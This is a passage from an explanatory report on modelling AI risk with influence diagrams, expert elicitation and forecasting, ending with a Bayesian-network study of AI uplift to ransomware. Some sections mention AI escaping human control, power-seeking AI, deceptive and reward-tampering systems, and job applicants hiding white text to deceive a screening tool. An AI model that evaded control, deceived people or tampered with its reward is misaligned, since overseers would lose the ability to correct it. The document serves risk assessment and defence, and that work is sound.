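Attackers pose a different difficulty because they learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into revealing passwords. If the first 100 messages fail, the criminals use what they learned to write the next one, so a model that treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed will underestimate the risk.

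The same applies to applicants who hide text in white letters. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of attempts. If applicants' chance of success stays the same, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is about 10%. But if they share tips online and their chance of success doubles after every 20 attempts, the probability is about 46%. The company could add a variable for what the applicants have learned, but it would have to guess how fast they learn. It would also have to revise the network whenever it improved the filter, because some applicants would then look for another way to deceive the tool.

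## What does an influence diagram add?

The ranking company can use a Bayesian network to calculate the probability of harm, which is 12.8% before anyone runs the bias test. To decide whether to sell the tool, the company also has to list its options and put a value on each outcome. An *influence diagram* adds these options and values to the network, so that the company can calculate which option has the best expected result.

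### Three kinds of node

A *node* is a point in the graph. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011), in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, give the standard conventions:

| Node | Drawn as | In the example | Meaning of an arrow into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Oval | Skewed data (S), biased ranking (B), test result (T), effective review (O), large-scale wrongful rejection (H) | The earlier variable affects the probabilities |
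| Decision | Rectangle | Release or withhold the tool (D) | The company knows the earlier variable when it decides |
| Value | Diamond | Money gained or lost (V) | The value depends on the earlier variable |

The company keeps its network and adds four arrows. T → D means the company sees the test result before deciding. D → H means the harm depends on the decision, since an unused tool can't reject anyone. D → V and H → V mean the value depends on both the decision and whether the harm occurs. There is no arrow from B to D because the company never observes the bias directly. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, describes the same situation in a factory, where a manager can't see whether a machine is out of alignment but can test a sample before shipping the product.

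An influence diagram adds decision nodes and a value node to a Bayesian network, though people often mention only the decisions. For example, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) says influence diagrams can be thought of as Bayesian networks with added decision nodes. Without the value node, the company could calculate that the probability of harm is 12.8% if it releases the tool and zero if it doesn't, and on that basis it would never release anything.

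Influence diagrams are also older than Bayesian networks. Bielza and colleagues trace them to 1973, when analysts at the Stanford Research Institute modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. They wanted to know whether gathering more intelligence would be worth the cost. Researchers credit the invention to Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (2005), a reprint of a paper from around 1980.

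### The release decision

Suppose that releasing the tool earns the company 100, large-scale wrongful rejection costs 1,000, and withholding the tool earns 0, all in thousands of euros. The rule is to choose the option with the highest *expected value*, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. For release, this is

EV(release) = 100 − 1,000 × P(H | what the company knows).

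Without the test, release is worth 100 − 127.5 = −27.5, so the company should withhold the tool. With the test, it can decide separately for each result:

| Test result | Probability of this result | Probability of harm if released | Expected value of release | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.725 | 0.050 | 50.3 | Release |
| Flag | 0.275 | 0.333 | −232.7 | Withhold |

The expected value of this plan is 0.725 × 50.3 + 0.275 × 0 = 36.5. The *value of information* is the best expected value with the information minus the best without it, here 36.5 − 0 = 36.5. The company should therefore pay up to €36,500 for the test.

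A fact has value in this sense only if it could change the decision. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) gives the example of a buyer who can't tell good products from bad ones and has to treat them alike, until an inspection lets the buyer choose only the good ones. If the testers' report reaches management after the launch, the arrow from T to D is missing and the test has no value for this decision.

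The same calculation shows which facts the company should try to learn:

| Fact learned before the decision | Value (thousands of euros) |
|---|---|
| Whether the ranking is biased | 60.0 |
| The result of the bias test | 36.5 |
| Whether the training data are skewed | 25.9 |
| Whether the human review will be effective | 17.5 |

The first row assumes a test that never errs, so it gives the most that any bias test could be worth. In the earlier sensitivity analysis, the training data had the largest effect on the estimate. But the fallible bias test is worth more than even a perfect check of the data, because clean data can still produce a biased ranking and skewed data don't always produce one.

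An influence diagram can also treat safeguards as decisions. Suppose the company can't run the test but could retrain the tool on clean data for 30, or pay 20 for a second reader who makes the review effective. With the probabilities of harm from the previous section, release is worth 100 − 63 − 30 = 7 with retraining, 100 − 65 − 20 = 15 with the second reader, and 100 − 38 − 50 = 12 with both. The second reader alone is the best choice.

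### Changing the cost of harm

Now suppose the company keeps the same probabilities but sets the loss from large-scale wrongful rejection at only 500. Releasing the tool without the test is then worth 100 − 63.75 = 36.25, so the default decision changes from withholding the tool to releasing it. With the test, the company would still release only after a clean result, for an expected value of 54.5, so the test is worth 54.5 − 36.25 = 18.25.

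The default flips at the *break-even* cost, where release and withholding are equally good:

100 / 0.1275 ≈ 784.

| Cost of the harm | Best decision without the test | Best decision with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Release | Release whatever the result | 0 |
| 500 | Release | Release only if clean | 18.25 |
| 784 | Either | Release only if clean | 44.3 |
| 1,000 | Withhold | Release only if clean | 36.5 |
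| 2,500 | Withhold | Withhold whatever the result | 0 |

Whoever sets the cost of harm can therefore determine the outcome, and whether anyone runs the test, without changing any probabilities. If that cost is below about 301, the company would release the tool even if the test raised a flag, so it has no reason to pay for the test.

A company could honestly arrive at a low figure for the harm by counting only its legal bills. It might start from the $365,000 that iTutorGroup paid to settle its age discrimination case. With a similar sum in euros, release without any test is worth about 53. But the settlement reflects the harm's cost to the company, and the applicants' losses could be much larger.

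The zero for withholding is also a judgement. Suppose employers would otherwise rely on recruiters whose prejudices have a 5% chance of causing the same harm. If that harm is valued at −1,000, withholding the tool is worth −50, and releasing it untested, at −27.5, is better than withholding it.

### Rights, victims and the public

Many lawyers would object to putting a price on discrimination. If the harm affects 400 people, a cost of 1,000 (€1 million) comes to €2,500 per person, and a large enough profit offsets it in the diagram. The method requires money and rights to go on the same scale. A textbook appendix, also called *Influence Diagrams*, includes "One Value Measure" among its three rules.

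Defenders of the method can reply that every release decision implies a number for how bad the harm would be. A company that believes the probabilities and releases the tool untested is acting as if that number were below 784, whether or not it writes the number down. That is a good reason to write it down, but it doesn't show that the company has a right to make the trade.

A better reply is to add a hard constraint, a rule that no profit can outweigh. Bielza and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook example about an electricity company choosing which reactor to build. A conventional reactor has an expected profit of $7.76 billion, and an untested advanced one $5.50 billion. For $1 billion, the company can test the advanced reactor's components first. Its best plan is to pay for the test and build the advanced reactor only if the result is excellent, which brings the expected profit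 to $8.13 billion. If the result is bad, the regulator won't license the advanced reactor, so the analyst assigns a very large negative value to building it after a bad result. That choice then never comes out as the best one.

The constraint has to apply to an action, such as releasing the tool after a flag. If the analyst gave the enormous negative value to wrongful rejection itself, the company could never release any tool, because the probability of harm is never zero. A ban on release after a flag changes the company's decision only if the company has rated the harm below 301, which is when applicants most need protection. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea behind "red lines" for AI, that some risks call for prohibition however large the benefits. These red lines borrow from the treaties on chemical and biological weapons.

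Adding everything into one number also hides who bears the harm. In the reactor example, the values are all profits and losses to the electricity company. A major accident counts as a $10 billion loss to the company, and harm to people who live nearby is left out. After an excellent test result, the advanced reactor has a 4% chance of a major accident and an expected profit about $2.3 billion higher than the conventional one. Once public losses are included, the conventional reactor would be the better choice if a major accident cost the public more than about $57 billion, assuming other accidents cost the public nothing.

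Separate value nodes make this visible. The diagram could have one value node for the ranking company and one for applicants. If the company releases the tool only after a clean result, its expected gain is 72.5 and the applicants' expected loss is 36. But Bielza and colleagues explain that a standard diagram adds its value nodes together, which gives 36.5 again. A regulator should therefore ask for the separate figures. These don't identify a single best option, so somebody has to defend the chosen trade-off openly.

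Another objection is that a provider has no mandate to set these values for the public. Companies could answer it by publishing break-even values instead of a single recommendation. The ranking company could state that releasing the tool untested is the best choice only if the harm is valued at less than 784, and that releasing it after a clean test is best only if the harm is valued at less than about 2,014. A regulator would then need to judge only whether the harm from discrimination is above or below these figures, without setting an exact value.

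These figures are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. In the sensitivity analysis, the probability of harm ranged from 5% to 28%, so the first break-even value could be anywhere from 2,000 down to about 357. That value also depends on the company's estimate of its own earnings, and would double if release earned 200.

People affected by a decision can also help to build the model. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a long dispute involving 22 organisations, including oil companies, environmental groups and fishermen, over what to do with old oil platforms off the Californian coast. After a shared model focused the discussion on particular assumptions, objectives and options, 20 of them agreed on a plan, which California made law. The account comes from people who favour such models, and a dispute over oil platforms may be easier to settle than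 one over discrimination, but the case shows that a provider need not choose the values alone.

Even when people agree on the values, the best option in the diagram may be illegal. In the example without the test, the second reader was worth 15 and retraining only 7. But under Article 9 of the AI Act, the company probably has to retrain the tool if that is technically feasible. The analyst should remove the options the law forbids before comparing the rest.

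### Influence diagrams for AI risk

In an early attempt to use influence diagrams for AI, Barrett and Baum combined them with fault trees to trace how a self-improving AI system could escape human control and cause a global catastrophe. Their decision nodes stood for five kinds of intervention, such as review boards for risky research and restrictions built into the AI system. They gave no values for the outcomes, and no probabilities because many of the quantities were so uncertain, so a reader can see where each intervention would act but can't calculate which is best.

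The main attempt so far is *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). The team started from an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that showed where people disagree about catastrophic risks from AI, and expanded it with a literature review and advice from experts. The result has several connected parts:

- analogies and general beliefs about AI
- the possible routes to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
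- how quickly its abilities would then grow
- whether training could produce systems with goals of their own
- what safety research could change
- how people could lose control

The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program for drawing influence diagrams and calculating with them. Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?* explains that one node, "Investment", represents the decision about which research to fund. The 2022 version was mainly a map of the arguments, and the team left most of the work of adding probabilities for a second phase. Many of the arrows mean only that information about one item should change people's estimate of another, not that the first causes the second, so adding probabilities would not be enough to calculate what a research programme would achieve.

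*A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports on part of the second phase. It uses an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith broke the risk into six steps and multiplied their probabilities, which gave a total of about 5%. Reviewers of the argument gave widely varying estimates, with a median of about 9%.

The project also tested what happens when people are less sure of each step. As uncertainty grew, the median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed. Expected value depends on the mean, so a decision-maker who looked only at the median would wrongly conclude that the risk had shrunk.

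This version calculates the probability of a catastrophe but doesn't use it to make decisions, such as whether to release a model. The project team doubted that anyone could defend an expected value based on such divergent estimates. That is a serious problem for the method in this field, although a break-even calculation would at least show whether the experts' disagreement affects the decision.

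Few people have used influence diagrams for AI risk since then, and no developer appears to have published one for a release decision. Koessler and Schuett mention Barrett and Baum's diagrams, but don't include influence diagrams among the ten techniques they selected for AI companies. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) continued the MTAIR project's work by using language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. Jackson and colleagues compare the two leading proposals for AI risk modelling, one based on scenarios and the other on Bayesian networks. Influence diagrams can handle large practical problems, though. Bielza and colleagues mention a large one for treating jaundice in newborns, built for a public hospital in Madrid.

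AI researchers do use *causal influence diagrams*, but for a different purpose. In these, an AI system makes the decision, and the value node is the objective that its developers train it to pursue. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to predict what a system has an incentive to do. In one example, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades. An applicant's race affects which school they attended, and the school helps to predict grades, so the best predictions may vary with race even if the model never sees it. If the university removes the school from the data, that incentive disappears. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists later uses, including studies of deception and of systems that tamper with their own reward. The ranking company could use a causal influence diagram to find out whether its tool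 has an incentive to use employment gaps, but would still need an ordinary influence diagram to decide whether to release the tool.

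## Where do the probabilities come from when data are scarce?

The ranking company can't calculate a probability of harm without numbers for the tables in its network, and for many AI risks nobody has measured those numbers. It can draw on four kinds of evidence, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. Measured frequencies. The company has recruiters reread 1,000 rejected applications and counts the mistakes.
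2. Test results. The company runs the tool on 1,000 made-up applications. The count is just as exact, but real applicants may write differently.
3. Analogies. The company borrows the error rate of an older screening tool and hopes that the new one is similar enough.
4. Expert judgement. The company asks people who know the field.

The order isn't strict. A thorough test of the current version can be better evidence than a frequency from a version the company has since retrained. Somebody also has to judge whether a measurement applies to the case being assessed, so all four involve some expert judgement.

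Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend asking experts formally when a decision is critical and data are absent or uninformative. Decisions about the most capable AI models fit that description. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers train these models instead of assembling them from parts they understand, so engineers have no blueprint from which to work out a failure rate. Even a lack of events is some evidence. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on their rate. But by the 3/*n* rule, thirty years without an attack would only limit the rate to about 10% a year, so experts would still have to judge how far below that limit it lies.

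### The IDEA protocol

If a manager asks a room of specialists for a probability, the most senior person may answer first and the others may fall into line. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) guards against this by keeping the estimates private. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, describe the steps. Suppose the company wants to know how often human review is effective, which was 0.5 in its network. It recruits eight people, including former recruiters and auditors. (Groups of 5 to 12 get most of the benefit.)

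1. **Investigate.** Each person studies the evidence and privately answers four questions. Out of 100 large employers, what is the lowest plausible number with effective review? What is the highest? What is the best estimate? How confident are you that your range contains the true number? One auditor answers 30, 60, 50 and 60%.
2. **Discuss.** Everyone sees all the answers, and the group talks about the reasons for them. Somebody may know that reviewers at busy firms spend twenty seconds on each application, or two people may find that they understood "effective" differently.
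3. **Estimate.** Each person answers again, privately. Nobody has to agree with the group.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the final answers, usually with equal weights.

The ranges must have the same confidence level before the analyst can combine them. To convert the auditor's 60% range to an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60. The new range runs from 50 − 20 × 80/60 ≈ 23 to 50 + 10 × 80/60 ≈ 63.

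IDEA modifies the *Delphi* method, in which experts usually stay anonymous and revise their answers over several rounds after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. IDEA adds open discussion and doesn't aim for consensus.

Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol with 58 experts in eight groups, who made predictions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much bleached coral the next survey would find. The group averages were often more accurate than the median individual, and discussion improved the final answers. Some individuals beat their group, but their credentials would not have identified them in advance.

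### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, picks out the better experts by testing them. They answer 10 to 15 *calibration questions* whose answers they don't know but the analyst already has or will get later. The ranking company could ask what share of rejected applicants deserved an interview at each of ten employers it has already audited. For each question, the experts give a middle figure and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

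The analyst then calculates two scores. *Statistical accuracy* is roughly the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would do at least this badly by luck. *Informativeness* is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert who always answers "between 0% and 100%" is never wrong but no use. The product of the two determines the weight. Here are two invented experts:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
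|---|---|---|
| True values inside the range | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.55 | 0.014 |
| Informativeness | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.55 | 0.028 |
| Weight | 95% | 5% |

B's ranges are twice as informative but miss far too often. According to *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), the analyst may also set a minimum score and give no weight to experts who fall below it.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises early evidence for Cooke's method. His performance weights had beaten equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but researchers had tested them on the same questions used to set them, and with the same scoring formula. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, dealt with the first problem by using 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest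 to test them. Performance weights still did better in 42 of 49 studies. They gave narrower ranges but were slightly less statistically accurate.

Cooke and colleagues also compared how close the groups' middle estimates came to the truth, which their scoring formula doesn't reward. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.65 times as large as the best performance weights did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were and using their answers. The performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%.

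Other evidence is mixed. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites studies in which equal weights did about as well as Cooke's weights or only slightly worse. Hemming and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to their reef data and concluded that they can help but don't always. Equal weights are probably good enough for the ranking company. Cooke's method is more attractive when experts disagree widely, but it needs calibration questions that resemble the real one, and these are hard to think of for an AI catastrophe.

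### Combining the estimates

Suppose three experts put the probability of large-scale wrongful rejection at 1%, 5% and 40%. In the release decision from the previous section, the company earns €100,000 from releasing the tool and loses €1 million if the harm occurs, so it should release the tool only if the probability is below 10%.

| Way of combining | Probability of harm | Expected value of release |
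|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.3% | −53 |
| Median | 5% | 50 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.6% | 34 |

For the last row, the analyst converts each probability into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability. Every row uses the same expert estimates, yet the company would withhold the tool if it used the mean and release it if it used either of the other two methods.

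The mean makes sense if one expert is right and nobody knows which. The median ignores how extreme the outer estimates are, so neither a careless answer nor a well-founded warning from one expert can change it much. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to estimates from confident sceptics. If the lowest estimate fell from 1% to one in a million, the mean would hardly move (15.0%), but the geometric mean of odds would drop to 0.3%. A company that chooses the rule after seeing the estimates can pick whichever rule gives the answer it prefers, so it should commit to a rule beforehand and publish the individual estimates.

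If one expert is confident that the tool misranks 0–1% of applicants and another that it misranks 10–11%, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5–6%, which both experts think is wrong. Cooke and colleagues call averaging the ends a common and rather severe mistake, and Hemming and colleagues combined ranges this way in their original reef study. Averaging the experts' probabilities instead would spread the result over both ranges and show the disagreement.

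Adding more experts may not help either. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) found that errors in experts' single-number forecasts are very *fat-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are fairly common. The average of these forecasts may never converge on a stable value, however many experts contribute.

### Forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has compared AI specialists with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. In 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI:

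| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

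The Olympiad question calls for some caution because it asked for a year. If AI were not going to win gold until 2035, the question would still be open and nobody would be counting it. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect on the forecasting site Metaculus, where including 35 events that happened ahead of schedule raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. The three test scores had a fixed date, so this effect can't explain those misses.

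The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. For the June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, respondents forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

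The panel also predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median prediction was 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

Disagreements about catastrophe are much larger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of those two figures is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. Reporting only one of these averages would leave out the most important finding, that informed people disagree.

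### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-term questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

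Choosing the right bots mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) likewise finds that equal weights work well for a group of strong language models but poorly when the group includes unreliable ones, in which case Cooke's weights work better.

On ForecastBench, another comparison, the best AI systems are statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. It also asks whether the AI systems are copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices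 reflect their probabilities. This worry seems fair, since *The Copier Line* finds that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they were shown.

Most entries in a Bayesian network are conditional probabilities, such as the probability of harm if the ranking is biased and the review is ineffective. Estimating these takes a different skill from ordinary forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Today's systems are probably better, but the institute is still building a test to measure this.

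### From next month to rare catastrophes

The questions in these contests resolve within months. A typical one, from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, is how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter. Forecasters can look up earlier quarters, read the news, and soon learn the answer. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they have no earlier cases to look up and often no market price to consult.

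Forecasters also get almost no feedback on rare events. Suppose one person puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Ten years without the disaster are 90% likely if the first is right and 99% likely if the second is, so a decade without it gives little evidence about which estimate is right. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 300 years without the disaster to rule out the 1% estimate.

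The 2022 tournament gave no evidence that skill at short-term questions improves judgements about long-term risks, though such skill might still be a sign of good judgement in general. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so even a perfect set of short-term calibration questions might not show whom to trust about catastrophe. Forecasting accuracy also varies by subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasts that were accurate on average but systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

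AI progress may be one of those areas. Astral Codex Ten writes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated it every year. One example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. An event with a 5% chance can happen without the forecast being wrong, and the underestimates of recent years may all come from a single mistake about the speed of progress. Still, a risk estimate that relies on the same forecasters could contain the same mistake.

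A company can still use good forecasters for the parts of a scenario that will resolve soon, such as whether criminals will use a certain kind of attack within a year. This gives the company a track record to check, but only for those parts.

### Variation and ignorance

Uncertainty about a harm has two parts. The earlier range of 100 to 400 wrongful rejections came from not knowing the tool's error rate. Rereading more applications would reduce this *epistemic* uncertainty. Even if the ranking company knew that the large employer wrongly rejects 8% of the group's 2,500 good applicants on average, the number would still vary by chance, mostly between about 170 and 230 a year. This variation is *aleatory* uncertainty, which studying the tool more closely won't reduce.

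A single probability can conceal the difference. Suppose 100 employers use the tool, and the experts put each employer's chance of large-scale wrongful rejection this year at 1%. They could mean either of these:

| What the experts believe | Expected number of employers affected | Chance that it affects at least five |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer has an independent 1% chance | 1 | 0.3% |
| There is a one in ten chance that the tool has a fault, which would give each employer a 10% chance; otherwise there is no risk | 1 | 9.8% |

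A regulator worried about widespread discrimination should treat these two cases very differently. There is no hidden fault to find in the first case, while in the second, a test that finds the fault would also answer most of the question.

The company should therefore report the variation as a spread of outcomes at a stated rate. It should report its ignorance as a range for the rate, with a confidence level and each expert's estimate. A simulation can keep the two separate. The computer draws one possible rate from the experts' estimates, simulates thousands of years at that rate, and plots a risk curve. It then repeats this with other rates to produce the family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick asked for.

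## What did Bayesian networks show about AI-assisted cyber attacks?

Cyber crime is a good field for trying these methods because it already does measurable damage and some data exist. SaferAI, the nonprofit that narrowed 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack route down to nine scenarios, built a Bayesian network for each scenario. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used these networks to estimate *uplift*, which is how much access to AI raises the risk from a given attacker.

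| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing followed by invoice fraud |
| One to three criminals | Data theft with bought passwords; phishing to steal and sell access |
| Gang of about ten | Overloading a company's website; ransomware against medium-sized firms; ransomware against large firms |
| Highly capable state group | Sabotage of a small power company; sabotage of a large one |
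| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against an arms maker |

Each network multiplies four factors:

annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

All damage is in dollars, to keep the scenarios comparable, although a long power cut can also kill people.

### Six steps

The researchers worked in this order:

1. Choose the scenarios.
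2. Break each one into the four factors, and break the attack itself into steps.
3. Estimate the *baseline*, the annual damage without useful AI.
4. Choose *key risk indicators*, which are measurements that serve as indirect evidence of risk. Here they are scores on two hacking tests for AI.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at each score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

For the second step, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' activities into 14 broad categories, such as getting into a network, moving through it and doing the final damage. They included a category only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. They mostly stayed at this general level because companies' networks differ too much for one detailed attack plan to fit them all, and data on individual methods are scarce.

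### One gang, without AI

In the scenario that the study documents most fully, a ransomware gang of about ten people breaks into a medium-sized firm (75 to 250 employees), copies its data, locks its files and demands money.

Nobody publishes a list of such gangs, so the researchers worked down from a rough total. They estimated that 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from larger operators, and assumed that 200 of these are gangs of the right size. Of those 200, 40% attack firms of this kind. Of the gangs that do, 40% both copy and lock the data, and 29% of those get in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to 10, with a range from 1 to 40.

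The study had three figures for the number of attacks a gang attempts each year. A gang's working time would allow about 150, records of past successes suggested 350, and the income a gang needs to stay motivated suggested 400. The study settled on 200. The figures of 350 and 400 assume that 10% of attacks succeed, but the study's own estimate is 6.4%. At that rate, the records of past successes would imply about 550 attempts, which is above the top of the study's range.

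The 6.4% comes from multiplying the steps. The five hardest have success rates of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, which leaves 11%, and the easier steps bring it down further. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000 on average, of which $650,000 is the cost of recovery. The rest is the ransom, which averages $550,000 but which only three victims in ten pay. The baseline is therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

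Murray and colleagues checked whether this estimate is plausible. It implies ransom income of $2.1 million per gang, and if everyone in the trade earned at that rate, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. One firm that tracks such payments counted $813 million in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but ransoms are only a fifth of the estimated damage, so the check provides little evidence about the rest.

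### How test scores enter the network

At the top of each network are two variables without parents, one for each test. Their values are the hardest task that an AI model can solve. Arrows run from the tests to the number of attackers, the attempts, the damage and the individual attack steps. Each step also depends on the one before it, so

P(success) = ∏ P(step *i* succeeds | step *i* − 1 succeeded, test score).

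Because a failure at any step ends the attack, this is enough to calculate the overall probability of success. But investigators couldn't use the network to work backwards, as the ranking company could with its own, and infer from a successful break-in which step had probably been easiest. The network also treats every step as a complete success or a complete failure, so it can't represent an attacker who copies half the data.

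For a fixed test score, then, the network is little more than a chain of multiplications. It adds a shared parent for many of the factors, so a better AI model raises them together.

The researchers considered about two dozen hacking tests and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They often rejected the others because the questions were multiple-choice or because a language model did the marking. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither test measures skill at negotiating a ransom, so the researchers used Cybench scores as a proxy.

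Converting a test result into a single "hardest task" also requires a rough approximation. The best system on record at the time had solved five of the 47 BountyBench tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then added ranks from the easiest task upward for as long as the total stayed within 113, which took them to the 14th task (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105). The network therefore treats the system as if it had solved the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones. The researchers call the procedure imperfect, and its flaws probably matter most for attacks that depend on one rare skill.

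### Nine experts and five simulated ones

No data connect a test score with the number of ransomware gangs, so experts have to judge how the two are related. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part followed the IDEA protocol. The ransomware scenario has ten factors, each estimated at five levels of difficulty, so every expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. The process takes weeks or months, and the nine experts covered only this scenario.

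For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in five roles, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. A second round didn't improve the answers, so they used only one round. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

Since the simulated experts also did the ransomware scenario, the two panels can be compared:

| | Human experts | Simulated experts |
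|---|---|---|
| Success of each attack step | Similar to the simulated experts | Within 6% of the humans on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Number of attackers, attempts and damage | Higher, and far apart from one another | Up to 70% lower |
| Harder test tasks | Higher estimates and much more uncertainty | Sometimes lower estimates than for easier tasks |
| Total uplift | Sometimes more than ten times the simulated figure | Much smaller |

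The last row follows from the second. If three factors are each 70% too low, their product is 0.3³ = 2.7% of what it should be, or nearly 40 times too low. Close agreement on the probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the total is accurate.

The human experts may not have been right. One gave a number three times lower than the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Careful experts should also be less sure of an estimate that is far from everyone else's, so the researchers correlated the width of each expert's ranges with the expert's distance from the group average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

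Between the two rounds, the experts disagreed about two questions that no hacking test can settle. The first was whether AI would bring in many new gangs. Some thought it would, since it supplies the technical skill. Others replied that skill isn't the main barrier, because a newcomer also needs criminal contacts and a reputation, and one large ransomware operator had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. The second was whether a model that is excellent at code would be any good at extortion.

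Lorenz and Fritz (2026) develop the simulated panels further in *Scalable Delphi*, using several rounds in which the simulated experts see one another's reasons. Fritz also worked on the SaferAI study. Lorenz and Fritz had to devise a way to test such panels, because people usually can't observe the quantities the panels estimate.

### From baseline to uplift

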